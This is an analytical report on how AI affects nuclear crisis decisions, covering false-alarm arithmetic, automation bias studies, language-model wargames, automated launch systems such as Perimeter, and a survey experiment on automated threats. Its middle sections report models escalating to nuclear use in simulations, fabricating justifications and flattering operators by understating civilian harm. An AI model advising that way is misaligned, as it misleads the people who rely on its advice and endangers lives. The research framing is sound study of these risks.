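| One | 8% | 8% |
| Two | 8% | 45% |
| Three | 8% | 88% |

The middle column applies only if the tools repeat one another completely. A leader who doesn't know how the tools work can't tell which column applies. Three agencies that buy software from different companies may still depend on the same satellite.

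### Less time to question the answer

People need time to correct a bad estimate. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, in October 1962, most of President Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes. Kennedy kept the discovery of the missiles secret for six days while they argued, and then chose a naval blockade.

AI can shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis. It can help a government's staff present targets and options within minutes, so a leader who waits seems to be wasting an advantage. The rival's staff can do the same, which makes waiting more dangerous. If a government expects an attack on its missile batteries within 30 minutes but needs an hour to get a new satellite image, it has to decide how to respond before it can check the warning.

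How much this matters for nuclear weapons depends on posture. SIPRI expects more risk of a hasty mistake from Russia and the United States, which keep missiles on high alert, than from states such as China and India, which typically store warheads apart from their launchers. The risk also depends on who must approve nuclear use. One person can order it in France, Russia and the United States, while China may require a collective decision, and each additional person who must agree adds another chance to notice an error.

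In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao, who expects planners to rely more on AI when timelines are extremely short. Zhao adds that outsiders do not know how far the major powers use AI for real decisions rather than wargames.

### Opacity, unfamiliar situations and deception

With older software, an analyst could often trace an alert to a rule, such as a count of ships above a set number. Large machine-learning models do not allow this, so an officer may be unable to tell whether a forecast of attack rests on a new radio intercept or on a resemblance to an old exercise. The officer can ask a language model for its reasons, but CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, warns that these models can fabricate justifications and so make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

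A nuclear crisis is also unlike anything in the training data. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, used AI players in a set of Napoleonic wargames. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation in the game. The AI players seem to have been repeating history instead of responding to the game. A military adviser with the same weakness might treat every crisis over Taiwan as a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the related example of a system rewarded in training for following existing doctrine, which may do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly.

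Rivals can exploit these weaknesses. A state planning an attack would want its enemy's software to report a quiet border, lowering p when it should rise. A state that only wants to deter might make its forces look readier than they are, which raises p and could provoke the attack it fears. A third party that wanted the two to fight could feed false data to either side. SIPRI notes that machine-learning systems are particularly vulnerable to attacks that corrupt their outputs, and that an enemy may also steal information from the models.

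The software can also mislead a leader by agreeing with him. IAPS describes systems that give operators the answers they want, for example by understating the harm to civilians. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) quotes a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's default behaviour left users more confident but "no closer to the truth". A president who already fears an attack might ask for evidence of one. If the assistant would have found some in a harmless week as well, its answer should not change p, but the president will probably raise p anyway.

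### The Patriot shoot-downs and the Petrov alarm

The clearest military cases of people accepting a machine's mistake come from the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew thought it was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their battery lacked some of its communications equipment, which made it harder to check with anyone else. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. On 2 April, Patriot operators who believed they were tracking a ballistic missile shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

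The Patriot crews faced the same problem with rare events as the leader in the example above. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, while Iraq launched few missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms, roughly the number of real missiles that Patriots engaged. The crews had trained much more to react quickly to missiles than to doubt the label on the screen.

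Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new satellite system, and ground radars had not detected anything. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

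Petrov treated five reports from one system as a single piece of evidence and looked for a second source. The Patriot crew had no second source and no time to wait for one. Petrov also had a theory of how a nuclear war would begin, which the software lacked.

SIPRI uses the Petrov case to show the value of human judgement. It is a good example, but its lesson is limited. Several senior officers stood between Petrov and a launch, and the radars would have detected no missiles, so the outcome probably did not depend on him alone. The case is also famous partly because he guessed correctly. An officer who reasoned the same way might dismiss a real attack of the limited kind that Acton thinks a frightened state might prefer.

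### Do people trust the software too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In the broadest military test of it, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft in a simulation, with advice from a human analyst or an algorithm.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident people were in themselves, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

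Those participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. In May 2025 a follow-up study gave the same kind of task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. According to Defense One (2026), the researchers wanted to know whether the pressures of battle would make soldiers more likely to trust faulty advice. The cadets scored nearly twice as high on AI knowledge as the comparison group, after a year in which the academy had made AI a special theme. On Horowitz and Kahn's curve, that level of knowledge should put many of them past the point of greatest bias.

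Other experiments found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested a close replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, reports strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the software's reasoning reduced the aversion. That is useful if the advice is good, but explanations that make people accept more advice will not necessarily help them reject bad advice.

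Crisis simulations suggest that people also react to how much authority an AI system has. Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University ran two large experiments in which military and policy professionals faced a crisis with no AI, with AI as an adviser or with AI that could make decisions. According to the university's summary (VCU), participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis when it was only an aid.

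CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an earlier series of games, held in early 2023, in which players with at least ten years of experience in national security managed a crisis between nuclear powers. Their knowledge of how far the other side had adopted AI varied, but this made no visible difference to their strategy. They generally tried to limit the conflict.

Experienced people do not automatically obey a computer, and they seem most reluctant when it advises killing many people. This is reassuring if an AI recommends a nuclear strike, but less so if it supplies information about enemy forces. An officer who would refuse a computer's advice to bomb a city may still accept its count of the launchers outside the city. By the time a briefing reaches a president, nobody may remember which sentences came from software.

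### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also tested what language models advise or do in simulated crises. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put models in charge of eight simulated nations. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) recounts that arms races developed even from a neutral start. All five models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback. The models are now several generations old, so the study matters mainly as the start of this research.

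Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, then had language models simulate the teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they shifted with changes in the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The game had no nuclear options, so it does not show how models and experts would compare in decisions about using nuclear weapons.

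In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

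At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Each model played 14 sides, because it also played one game against itself, so Payne's percentages convert into these counts:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
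| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

The accidents came from a rule of the game that occasionally replaced a model's move with a more violent one without telling the other side. This happened in 86 per cent of the games. Jacobs's article wrongly presents that figure as the share of games in which models went beyond their own reasoning. Gemini was the only model to deliberately choose all-out war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

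Deadlines sharply changed how GPT-5.2 played. It used tactical nuclear weapons when playing one of its six sides in games without a deadline, and all eight of its sides in games with one. Its rivals did not expect this. In one game it had held back for 18 turns, and Gemini cited that record when it forecast a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead ordered a wide nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then turned into all-out war. Gemini's forecast relied on its rival's past behaviour and failed when the rival's situation changed, which is when a real leader would most need an accurate forecast.

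No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. After a model crossed the tactical threshold, its opponent de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time.

A larger test produced much milder results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Varying the countries and wording gave 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time and threatening to use them 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

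The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a staff that asks it five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that advice at least once. An officer who already favours the threat could then present that answer to his superiors.

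### Prompts, goals and stakes

Part of the gap between Payne's 95 per cent and the benchmark's 2 per cent arises because Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. A game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried a separate 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use. Reaching 95 per cent would require a chance of about 9 per cent per decision. The remaining difference presumably comes from the models and from the design of the game, which had a winner.

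The goals of AI players seem to matter a great deal. League and Dawson simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which AI players set their own aims, and the players found ways out of it, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. But the researchers ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves, so they can't tell whether the goals or the lack of a menu of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's.

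The wording and even the language of a prompt can matter as much. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians and said that the leadership expected to win. Five models recommended a launch in nearly every condition. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When an English prompt also specified which language to reason in, the model recommended a launch 93 per cent of the time with English reasoning and 37 per cent with Japanese. In Japanese, the model often brought up moral costs that the prompt had left out.

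That game made a launch the best move by design, and Touchent presented it as a game partly because several models refuse to answer a direct question about nuclear use. It is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a real strike, but it shows that an AI adviser's caution can depend on a setting that a military buyer might not think to test.

Models' advice also varies with the country they are advising, but tests disagree about how. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea (31 per cent) and least often when advising the United States (10 per cent). But CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, which covers foreign policy more widely, found that eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. Some of these differences may be sensible,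 since nuclear doctrines differ.

Panda and Reddie (2026) think, in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, that the models' training texts explain much of the escalation. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and private doubts seldom reach the training data. Panda and Reddie conclude that we can learn about language models from such games, but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

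The games also put the models in the wrong role for that purpose. Payne's models played national leaders, whereas armed forces use models as aides to people who can ignore them. Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice, but only through a single multiple-choice question, and no human read the answer. Neither study has a human comparison group. The models had nothing at stake, though the same is true of human players in a wargame. A useful next experiment would give human teams the same nuclear crisis with and without an AI adviser and compare their estimates of p.

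### How AI could make a crisis safer

The same software could bring p closer to the truth. If engineers cut the false alarms in the earlier example from 10 per cent of harmless weeks to 1 per cent, false alerts would fall from 99 to about ten in 1,000 weeks. If the system also catches 90 per cent of real preparations, a week without an alert should lower p from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, giving a leader who trusts the system less reason to raise alert levels as a precaution.

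A drawback of better software is that each remaining alert is more convincing. With only ten false alerts against nine real ones, the probability p that an attack is real is about 48 per cent after an alert, which is above two of the three thresholds. A second system of the same quality with its own sensors would remedy this, because both would give a false alarm in the same week only about once in 10,000 weeks. Software makes such checks easier, since a government can process radar, infrared and radio data separately and compare the results. The reflected sunlight that set off the satellite warning Petrov received would probably not have fooled a system that checked several sources.

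Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. In an illustrative case, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, staff need eight minutes to assess the warning, and an order to retaliate must go out ten minutes before impact. This leaves the leader 12 minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to two minutes, the leader has 18. If the missile arrives in 15 minutes, an eight-minute assessment would end three minutes after the deadline for the order, while a two-minute assessment would leave three minutes to decide.

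Officers who have been awake for 30 hours will not check the fortieth option as carefully as the first, but a program can apply the same legal and factual checks to every option. It can also search old exercises for an innocent explanation of the rival's movements, produce arguments against the plan that everyone in the room prefers, and suggest options that a staff has missed. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed answers to a sample of prompts, the models did so in 19 per cent of the escalation cases. Across all subjects, the alternatives they proposed tended to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

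Governments can also choose a cautious AI adviser, since the large effects of goals, language and training suggest that developers could make a model that recommends ways out of a crisis. They could as easily make one that recommends ways to win, and a defence ministry may prefer it. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player and lost every time, because its restraint became predictable and its rivals exploited it. A government with a cautious adviser would not have to be so predictable if people still made the decisions.

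The benefits of AI advice and warning in a crisis depend on how governments use them. If AI saves a headquarters six minutes of analysis, the president can have six more minutes to decide, or the headquarters can attack six minutes sooner. If the rival also has faster weapons and software, the time saved may be lost. A second source of warning helps only if it uses separate sensors, which cost far more than another program to read the existing ones.

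## AI in nuclear command and automated launch

If a leader believes a warning and decides to strike, the order still has to reach the missile crews. Governments reveal little about the systems used to give and transmit that order. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to many of these systems. They can only assume that it mostly does support work, such as running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces, and that it is not used for launch authority, targeting or crisis advice.

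In June 2026 the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Nuclear projects have continued, including work to protect nuclear command from cyberattack. These assessments rest on public information, so a secret programme could prove them wrong.

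### Six functions of nuclear command

AI could contribute to every function of nuclear command and launch: detecting an attack, assessing the warning, preparing options, carrying messages, authorising a strike and launching the weapons. However, there is little evidence of its use. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) surveys official documents and press reports from the three countries. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) discusses all nine nuclear-armed states.

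| Function | What AI could do | Reported use | What outsiders do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Spot a launch in radar and satellite data | Several states have explored it; nobody has directly linked AI to launch-on-warning systems | Whether machine learning already filters the data |
| Assessment | Compare sensors and estimate whether an attack is real | None confirmed | How far leaders' briefings depend on AI |
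| Planning | Match weapons to targets and revise plans as targets move | US Strategic Command has said that it will use AI to speed up human decisions | Whether software already proposes nuclear targets |
| Communication | Detect intruders and find working routes for messages | American work on cybersecurity | Whether the links that carry launch orders use it |
| Authorisation | Recommend a decision, or make one | None; just over half of nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep humans in control, according to SIPRI (2025) | What each state means by control |
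| Launch | Send the order without a crew | The Soviet Union automated part of this step, without AI | Whether Russia has since added AI |

Engineers can test missile-warning software against real launches because countries fire test missiles every year, but nuclear crises have been too rare to test software that assesses an enemy's intentions in the same way. Su and colleagues think this shortage of data pushes developers towards language models, and they point to studies and wargames suggesting that such models could contribute to escalation or nuclear use.

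Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on nuclear policy, wants to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons but allow it elsewhere in nuclear command. In the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*, he calls a general ban on AI in nuclear command "profoundly wrong" because early warning would benefit so much. But warning shapes the decision, because a president with a few minutes and a single assessment has little else to go on.

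Neighbouring states may not have even a few minutes to assess an attack. In May 2025 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead, and they see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to use more AI. But software that identified the missile in one second still could not have determined whether its warhead was nuclear, because radar can't show what is inside a warhead.

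The evidence suggests that American use of AI in planning is at an early stage. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would need data scientists with AI expertise to make full use of the technology. Saalman finds more concrete examples in work further from any launch. Drones scan the surfaces of B-52 bombers for maintenance crews, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it would supply its models to as many as 15,000 researchers in the American national laboratories, partly for work on nuclear security. Mistakes in this work could be serious, but people would usually have days or months to find them.

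### Perimeter

The Soviet Union worried that an American first strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Its answer was Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which entered service in the mid-1980s. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

1. Someone activated the system, which otherwise stayed dormant.
2. A network of sensors looked for radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure that would indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
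3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

The officer could then fire rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the nuclear missiles. Perimeter followed fixed rules, used no machine learning, and left the last step to a person. Schwartz and Horowitz think it may still be active in some form.

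A system like this can make a crisis safer. The state in the earlier example has 60 warheads and would lose 20 per cent of them to a first strike. It gets 48 warheads through if it launches before the attack lands and 38 if it waits, provided that someone survives to give the order. If the attack has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone who could do so, the average number that get through after waiting falls to 19. A backup that works nine times out of ten raises that average to about 36. Waiting then reduces the number that get through by 12 instead of 29, so the leaders have less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

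The system could also launch by mistake. Suppose that in a given crisis the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of registering an explosion that isn't an enemy attack, the link has a 1 in 50 chance of breaking, and the officer launches half the time. If these events are independent, the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 in 100,000. But if one of the state's own warheads exploded near a command post, it might both trigger the sensors and cut the link. If the link breaks in half of the cases in which the sensors go off, the chance of a mistaken launch rises to 1 in 4,000.

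The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and it became widely known in the West only in the 1990s. Since a secret system can't deter an adversary, Perimeter seems to have been meant to reassure Soviet leaders that they could safely wait before ordering a launch.

### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, much larger than an ordinary torpedo, that would carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy's coast. It automates the weapon's journey rather than the order to fire it. President Putin unveiled it in 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under nuclear power. The US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review described it as an "undersea autonomous torpedo".

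Russia has not explained how autonomous Poseidon is. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a deep-running vehicle must steer itself for most of the way. A voyage of 10,000 kilometres would take about four days at an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour. Nothing public suggests that Poseidon could launch without a human order.

Unlike a ballistic missile, Poseidon could still be on its way if the two governments agreed to a ceasefire on the second day, and Russia might be unable to recall it. But Poseidon is far too slow to destroy missiles in a surprise attack. Its main use would be retaliation, because it would travel underneath American missile defences.

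### The argument for an American Dead Hand

According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019, and again in a later article, that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter a nuclear attack on Washington. In their view, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a president too little time to respond, and might cripple American command before anyone ordered retaliation. If staff need two minutes to assess a warning and an order must go out ten minutes before impact, a missile that arrives in ten minutes leaves the president no time. They reason that an enemy who knew retaliation was automatic would gain nothing by attacking too fast for a president to respond.

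Lowther and McGiffin identify a real weakness, because surviving warheads are useless if nobody can order their launch. But the United States can retaliate after an attack has landed. Its submarines at sea would survive, and it has a line of presidential succession and airborne command posts. An enemy would have to defeat all of these to prevent retaliation, so the benefit of automating launch is small.

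The trigger for an American system would also depend on its purpose. The Soviet Perimeter system waited for a nuclear explosion, which is hard to mistake for anything else. A system designed to launch before enemy missiles landed would have to act on data from warning systems, which have given false alarms. Automating launch because leaders have less time to decide would therefore produce a more dangerous system than Perimeter.

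Schwartz and Horowitz list other objections. Automated systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, as when flight-control software contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They can also act faster than people can intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped to erase about $1 trillion from the value of American stocks within minutes. Share prices recovered, but the damage from a mistaken nuclear launch could not be undone. Hackers might trigger or prevent a launch. Machine learning would add to these problems because its errors are harder to predict than those of systems that follow fixed rules. Almost all scholars, including those who are fairly optimistic about nuclear automation, see a substantial risk in removing people from the launch decision.

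### States that fear losing their leaders

According to ChinaTalk's introduction to its interview, the United States has no need for an automated chain of command, but Russia does. One likely reason is that Russia relies less on submarines and more on land-based missiles, which depend on orders arriving quickly. Automation should appeal even more to a state with few warheads, a small territory and only a handful of people who can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

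AI may increase this fear. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, includes groups of leaders among the moving targets that militaries could not track reliably until recently. He compares tracking them to the way American car insurers monitor drivers who use a phone app in return for a discount. An insurer can tell from speed, location and braking whether a parent or a teenager is driving. An intelligence service with similar data from the phones and vehicles around a head of state might work out which convoy is carrying the leader.

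North Korea has come closest to announcing an automatic response. Its nuclear law of September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the missiles or officers would carry out orders given in advance.

Governments have long relied on people to make nuclear retaliation possible if leaders cannot order it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*, an early version of their study, that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. According to Saalman, India's official doctrine provides for alternative chains of command for retaliation.

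Each method requires a leader to trust officers with nuclear weapons. A ruler who fears a coup may prefer a machine because it can't take part in one. But the ruler may also dislike giving up personal control, and the machine's engineers could still tamper with it. Even the Soviet leadership, which distrusted its officers, kept one in the bunker rather than fully automate launch.

### Automating a threat

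The Soviet Union built Perimeter to answer a nuclear attack. A government could also automate a nuclear threat to coerce others, for example by invading a neighbour and announcing that its computers will launch nuclear weapons if anyone comes to help. An opponent can easily avoid triggering automated retaliation because it seldom wants to launch a nuclear attack, but it may have promised its allies the ordinary military response that would trigger a coercive system. That trigger would be a conventional event, such as the take-off of strike aircraft, which happens far more often than a nuclear explosion and is much easier to misinterpret. The government would also have to make the system public for the threat to have any effect.

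The logic of automated launch comes from Schelling's work on brinkmanship. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are hard to believe because a leader who carried one out would probably destroy his own country. A computer takes that into account only if it is programmed to.

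Suppose NATO would gain 50 by defending an invaded member if Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon, and would lose 200 if it did. Defending is worthwhile if the chance of nuclear use is below 20 per cent. NATO thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Putin would order a nuclear strike himself, so it fights. Russia then announces an automated system that would launch 90 per cent of the time if NATO defended the member. If r is the probability that the system is switched on, the chance of nuclear use is 0.9 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r), which exceeds 20 per cent when r is above about 18 per cent. NATO should therefore back down even if it is 80 per cent sure that the system is off.

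### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in *Delegating Destruction* with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, Putin is still in power and Russia still has a large nuclear arsenal. He publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

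One version of the scenario left the final decision to Putin. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirmed in both versions that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version that the system was on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether Britain should cross it.

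The first study, in September 2023, recruited 800 members of the public, each of whom saw only one threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and used milder wording. It dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, since a real system might allow someone to override the computer. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of parliament (MPs). Because this sample was small, Schwartz and Horowitz showed each MP both threats, in random order.

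The table shows the effect of automating the threat, compared with leaving the decision to Putin:

| Measure | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% for both |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
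| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. Support for crossing it still ranged from 42 to 47 per cent, depending on the version, so the automated threat failed to deter a large share of respondents. Among the 117 MPs, a nine-point drop means that about ten changed sides.

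The MPs' answers are harder to explain than the public's. They thought both threats equally likely to be carried out, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. But a politician who weighed only the expected cost of nuclear war would treat an uncertain 39 per cent the same as a firm one, so this explanation works only if the MPs disliked uncertainty itself. The other suggestion is that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

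Schwartz and Horowitz also expected the automated threat to work against Russia by making the British feel more threatened and more willing to spend on defence. The first study found no significant difference, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed people. *Out of the Loop* compared the automated threat with a vaguer one that did not explicitly mention nuclear use, and found that the automated threat increased the public's sense of threat and support for military spending, and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Much of this effect therefore seems to come from making an explicit nuclear threat, whether or not it is automated.

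### Why a real threat might work less well

The participants faced an imaginary war and answered alone. In a real crisis, British ministers would have secret intelligence, advice from officials and allies to consult, and the American president's view would probably matter more than theirs. Schwartz and Horowitz tested only one country under threat, and all the evidence concerns a crisis that has already begun. The MPs also saw both threats, so some may have noticed what the researchers were comparing. The best-supported finding is that automation made ordinary people think a threat more likely to be carried out, while the evidence that it would change a government's decision is weaker.

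Russia would also have to convince a real opponent that the system was on, whereas intelligence agencies told the scenario's participants that it was. An opponent can see a driver throw a steering wheel out of the window, but cannot see software, which a technician can also switch off. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly or send private messages about it. A test with unarmed missiles would show that the system worked, but not that it was on during a crisis. In the example above, NATO would fight if it put the chance that the system was on at 10 per cent.

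NATO might have good reason to doubt the claim, because an activated system would also endanger Russia. Allied aircraft routinely fly over the Baltic states, and the software would have to distinguish a patrol or an exercise from the start of an attack. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of making that mistake each day, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in a 90-day standoff would be about 8.6 per cent. NATO would probably retaliate after such a launch. If two rivals both automated their threats, an error in either system could start a nuclear war, and neither leader could stop it by backing down.

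A leader who understood the risks of an automated launch system would be tempted to announce it but secretly leave it off. Opponents could reason the same way, so the more dangerous the system appeared, the less they might believe it was on. The greatest danger would come from a leader who expected this disbelief and turned the system on to make the threat real.

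## How nuclear-armed states might respond

A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack has less extreme options than letting a computer launch weapons by itself. Each makes retaliation more certain but adds its own danger.

| Response | How it restores confidence | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads | More survive, even if an attacker destroys the same share | The rival may fear a first strike and build more too |
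| Mobile launchers or submarines | An attacker has to search for them | Dispersal in a crisis can look like preparation for an attack |
| Higher alert | Weapons can leave their bases or launch sooner | Warheads sit on missiles, so accidents and unauthorised launches become likelier |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack lands | A false alarm could start a war |
| Delegated authority | Retaliation no longer depends on a few leaders surviving | More people can launch by mistake |
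| Lower declared threshold | A rival may hesitate to attack even with conventional weapons | More events can trigger nuclear use, and backing down costs more |
| Its own AI | Faster warning, better hiding, quicker orders | Errors are hard to predict, and the rival can't tell what the software is for |

The state in the earlier example has 60 warheads and expects only about two to get through after a first strike. To get 40 through by building alone, it would need 1,000 warheads. If it hid its 60 well enough to lose only 20 per cent to the strike, 38 would get through. Hiding warheads also frightens a rival less than building more, because 60 warheads can't disarm a large nuclear power however well they are hidden.

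A small or heavily watched country has few places to hide its weapons, and new submarines take years to build. A government that already owns good radars and satellites can adopt launch on warning more quickly, and in this example doing so gets 48 warheads through. But the decision to launch then depends on the warning being right.

Delegating launch authority has a similar drawback. Suppose a government lets ten commanders launch on their own judgement, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misreading a crisis badly enough to do so. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one launches wrongly is nearly 10 per cent. Requiring two officers at each post to agree would cut that chance to about 0.1 per cent, if the two also err independently, but an attack that killed either officer would then leave the post unable to launch.

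Software that detects faint submarine sounds can protect a state's own submarines or hunt a rival's, so even a defensive use of AI may worry the other side. Su and colleagues describe a further pressure, the fear that sensors will miss a stealthy attack (a false negative). A government with that fear will set its software to raise the alarm on weaker evidence, which will cause more false alarms.

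### How a vague fear can double an arsenal

Planners can size an arsenal by the number of warheads they expect to get through, and AI makes that number harder to estimate. Suppose a government wants 100 to get through missile defences that stop 20 per cent. If it expects a first strike to destroy 80 per cent of its force, it needs 625 warheads, about as many as China has now. If it thinks better tracking software might raise the loss to 90 per cent, an estimate nobody can check, the requirement doubles to 1,250.

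A state may build new missile silos because it estimates that it would lose more of its missiles in a first strike. Its rival can photograph the silos but can't see the estimate that prompted them, so it may conclude that the state wants a first-strike force. The rival may then add warheads or sensors to cover the new silos, which raises the state's expected losses again. This kind of arms-race instability can arise without either side changing its intentions.

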